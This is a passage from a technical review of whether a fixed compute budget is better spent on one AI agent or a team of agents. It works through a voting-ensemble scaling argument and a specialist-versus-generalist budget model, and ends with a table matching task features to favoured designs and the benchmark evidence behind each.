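*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) asks whether a fixed budget $B$ should go to one agent or be divided among $n$ agents that vote. The answer depends on how quickly an agent improves with a larger budget. In the simplest case, the votes are independent and each agent leans only slightly towards the right answer, by an amount proportional to its budget to the power $\beta$. Each of $n$ agents then has a lean proportional to $(B/n)^\beta$, and combining their votes strengthens the signal by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The total signal is proportional to

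$$\sqrt{n}\left(\frac{B}{n}\right)^{\beta} = B^{\beta}\,n^{1/2-\beta}$$

Dividing the budget helps if $\beta$ is below one half and hurts if it is above. So a team becomes attractive once more thinking no longer improves a single agent much. Tran and Kiela's results fit this pattern, with the ensemble 8.5 points behind the single agent at 1,000 tokens and nearly level at 10,000. As with any vote, the benefit is smaller when the agents make the same errors.

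*The Wealth of Agents* (2026) applies a budget to building agents instead of running them. A developer with budget $b$ chooses how capable an agent will be at each of $m$ skills, subject to

$$\sqrt{q_1^2 + q_2^2 + \dots + q_m^2} \le b$$

which builds in diminishing returns for each skill. With two skills and a budget of 1, a specialist reaches 1 in one skill and 0 in the other, while a balanced generalist reaches about 0.71 in both. Two developers who build one specialist each can therefore serve every request at level 1, if a router always picks the right one. Two generalists with the same budgets would offer only 0.71.

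But the pair of specialists costs 2 in total. With that whole budget, one developer could use the same formula to build a generalist with 1.41 in both skills, better than either specialist at its own job. Under these assumptions, specialists do better only when separate developers can't pool their budgets. This fits the earlier comparisons, in which specialists beat general models of the same size more easily than they beat much larger ones. The result depends on the assumed form of diminishing returns and ignores the cost of running the larger generalist.

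A fair experiment would therefore count the cost of training as well as use. For the licence check, it might compare a trained licence model with a general agent that has the same checklist, documents and spending limit. Without such a test, the evidence supports only choosing a design based on the features of the task.

| Feature of the task | Favoured design | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parts use separate sources and don't wait for one another | Team with an orchestrator | Large gains on Finance Agent, possibly helped by extra turns |
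| Each step depends on the one before | Single agent | Losses of 39 to 70 per cent on PlanCraft |
| One agent already succeeds at least half the time | Single agent, unless a trial run favours a team | The 45 per cent rule from Kim and colleagues, which is approximate |
| The necessary facts fit easily in one context | Single agent with enough thinking tokens | Tran and Kiela's equal-budget tests |
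| The material exceeds one context window | Team with separate contexts | Anthropic's 2025 system, without a matched budget |
| Most of the input is corrupted | Sequential team | Tran and Kiela's tests with artificial damage |
| Speed matters more than cost | Parallel team | Research time cut by up to 90 per cent at Anthropic |
| The user wants many different ideas | One agent asked for several answers | Encheng and colleagues' tests with identical prompts |
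| The task involves many tools | Unclear | Weak statistics and a small gain for the best team on WorkBench |
| A part needs private documents or a separately trained model | Separate agent for that part | Practical necessity, since no matched-budget test covers it |
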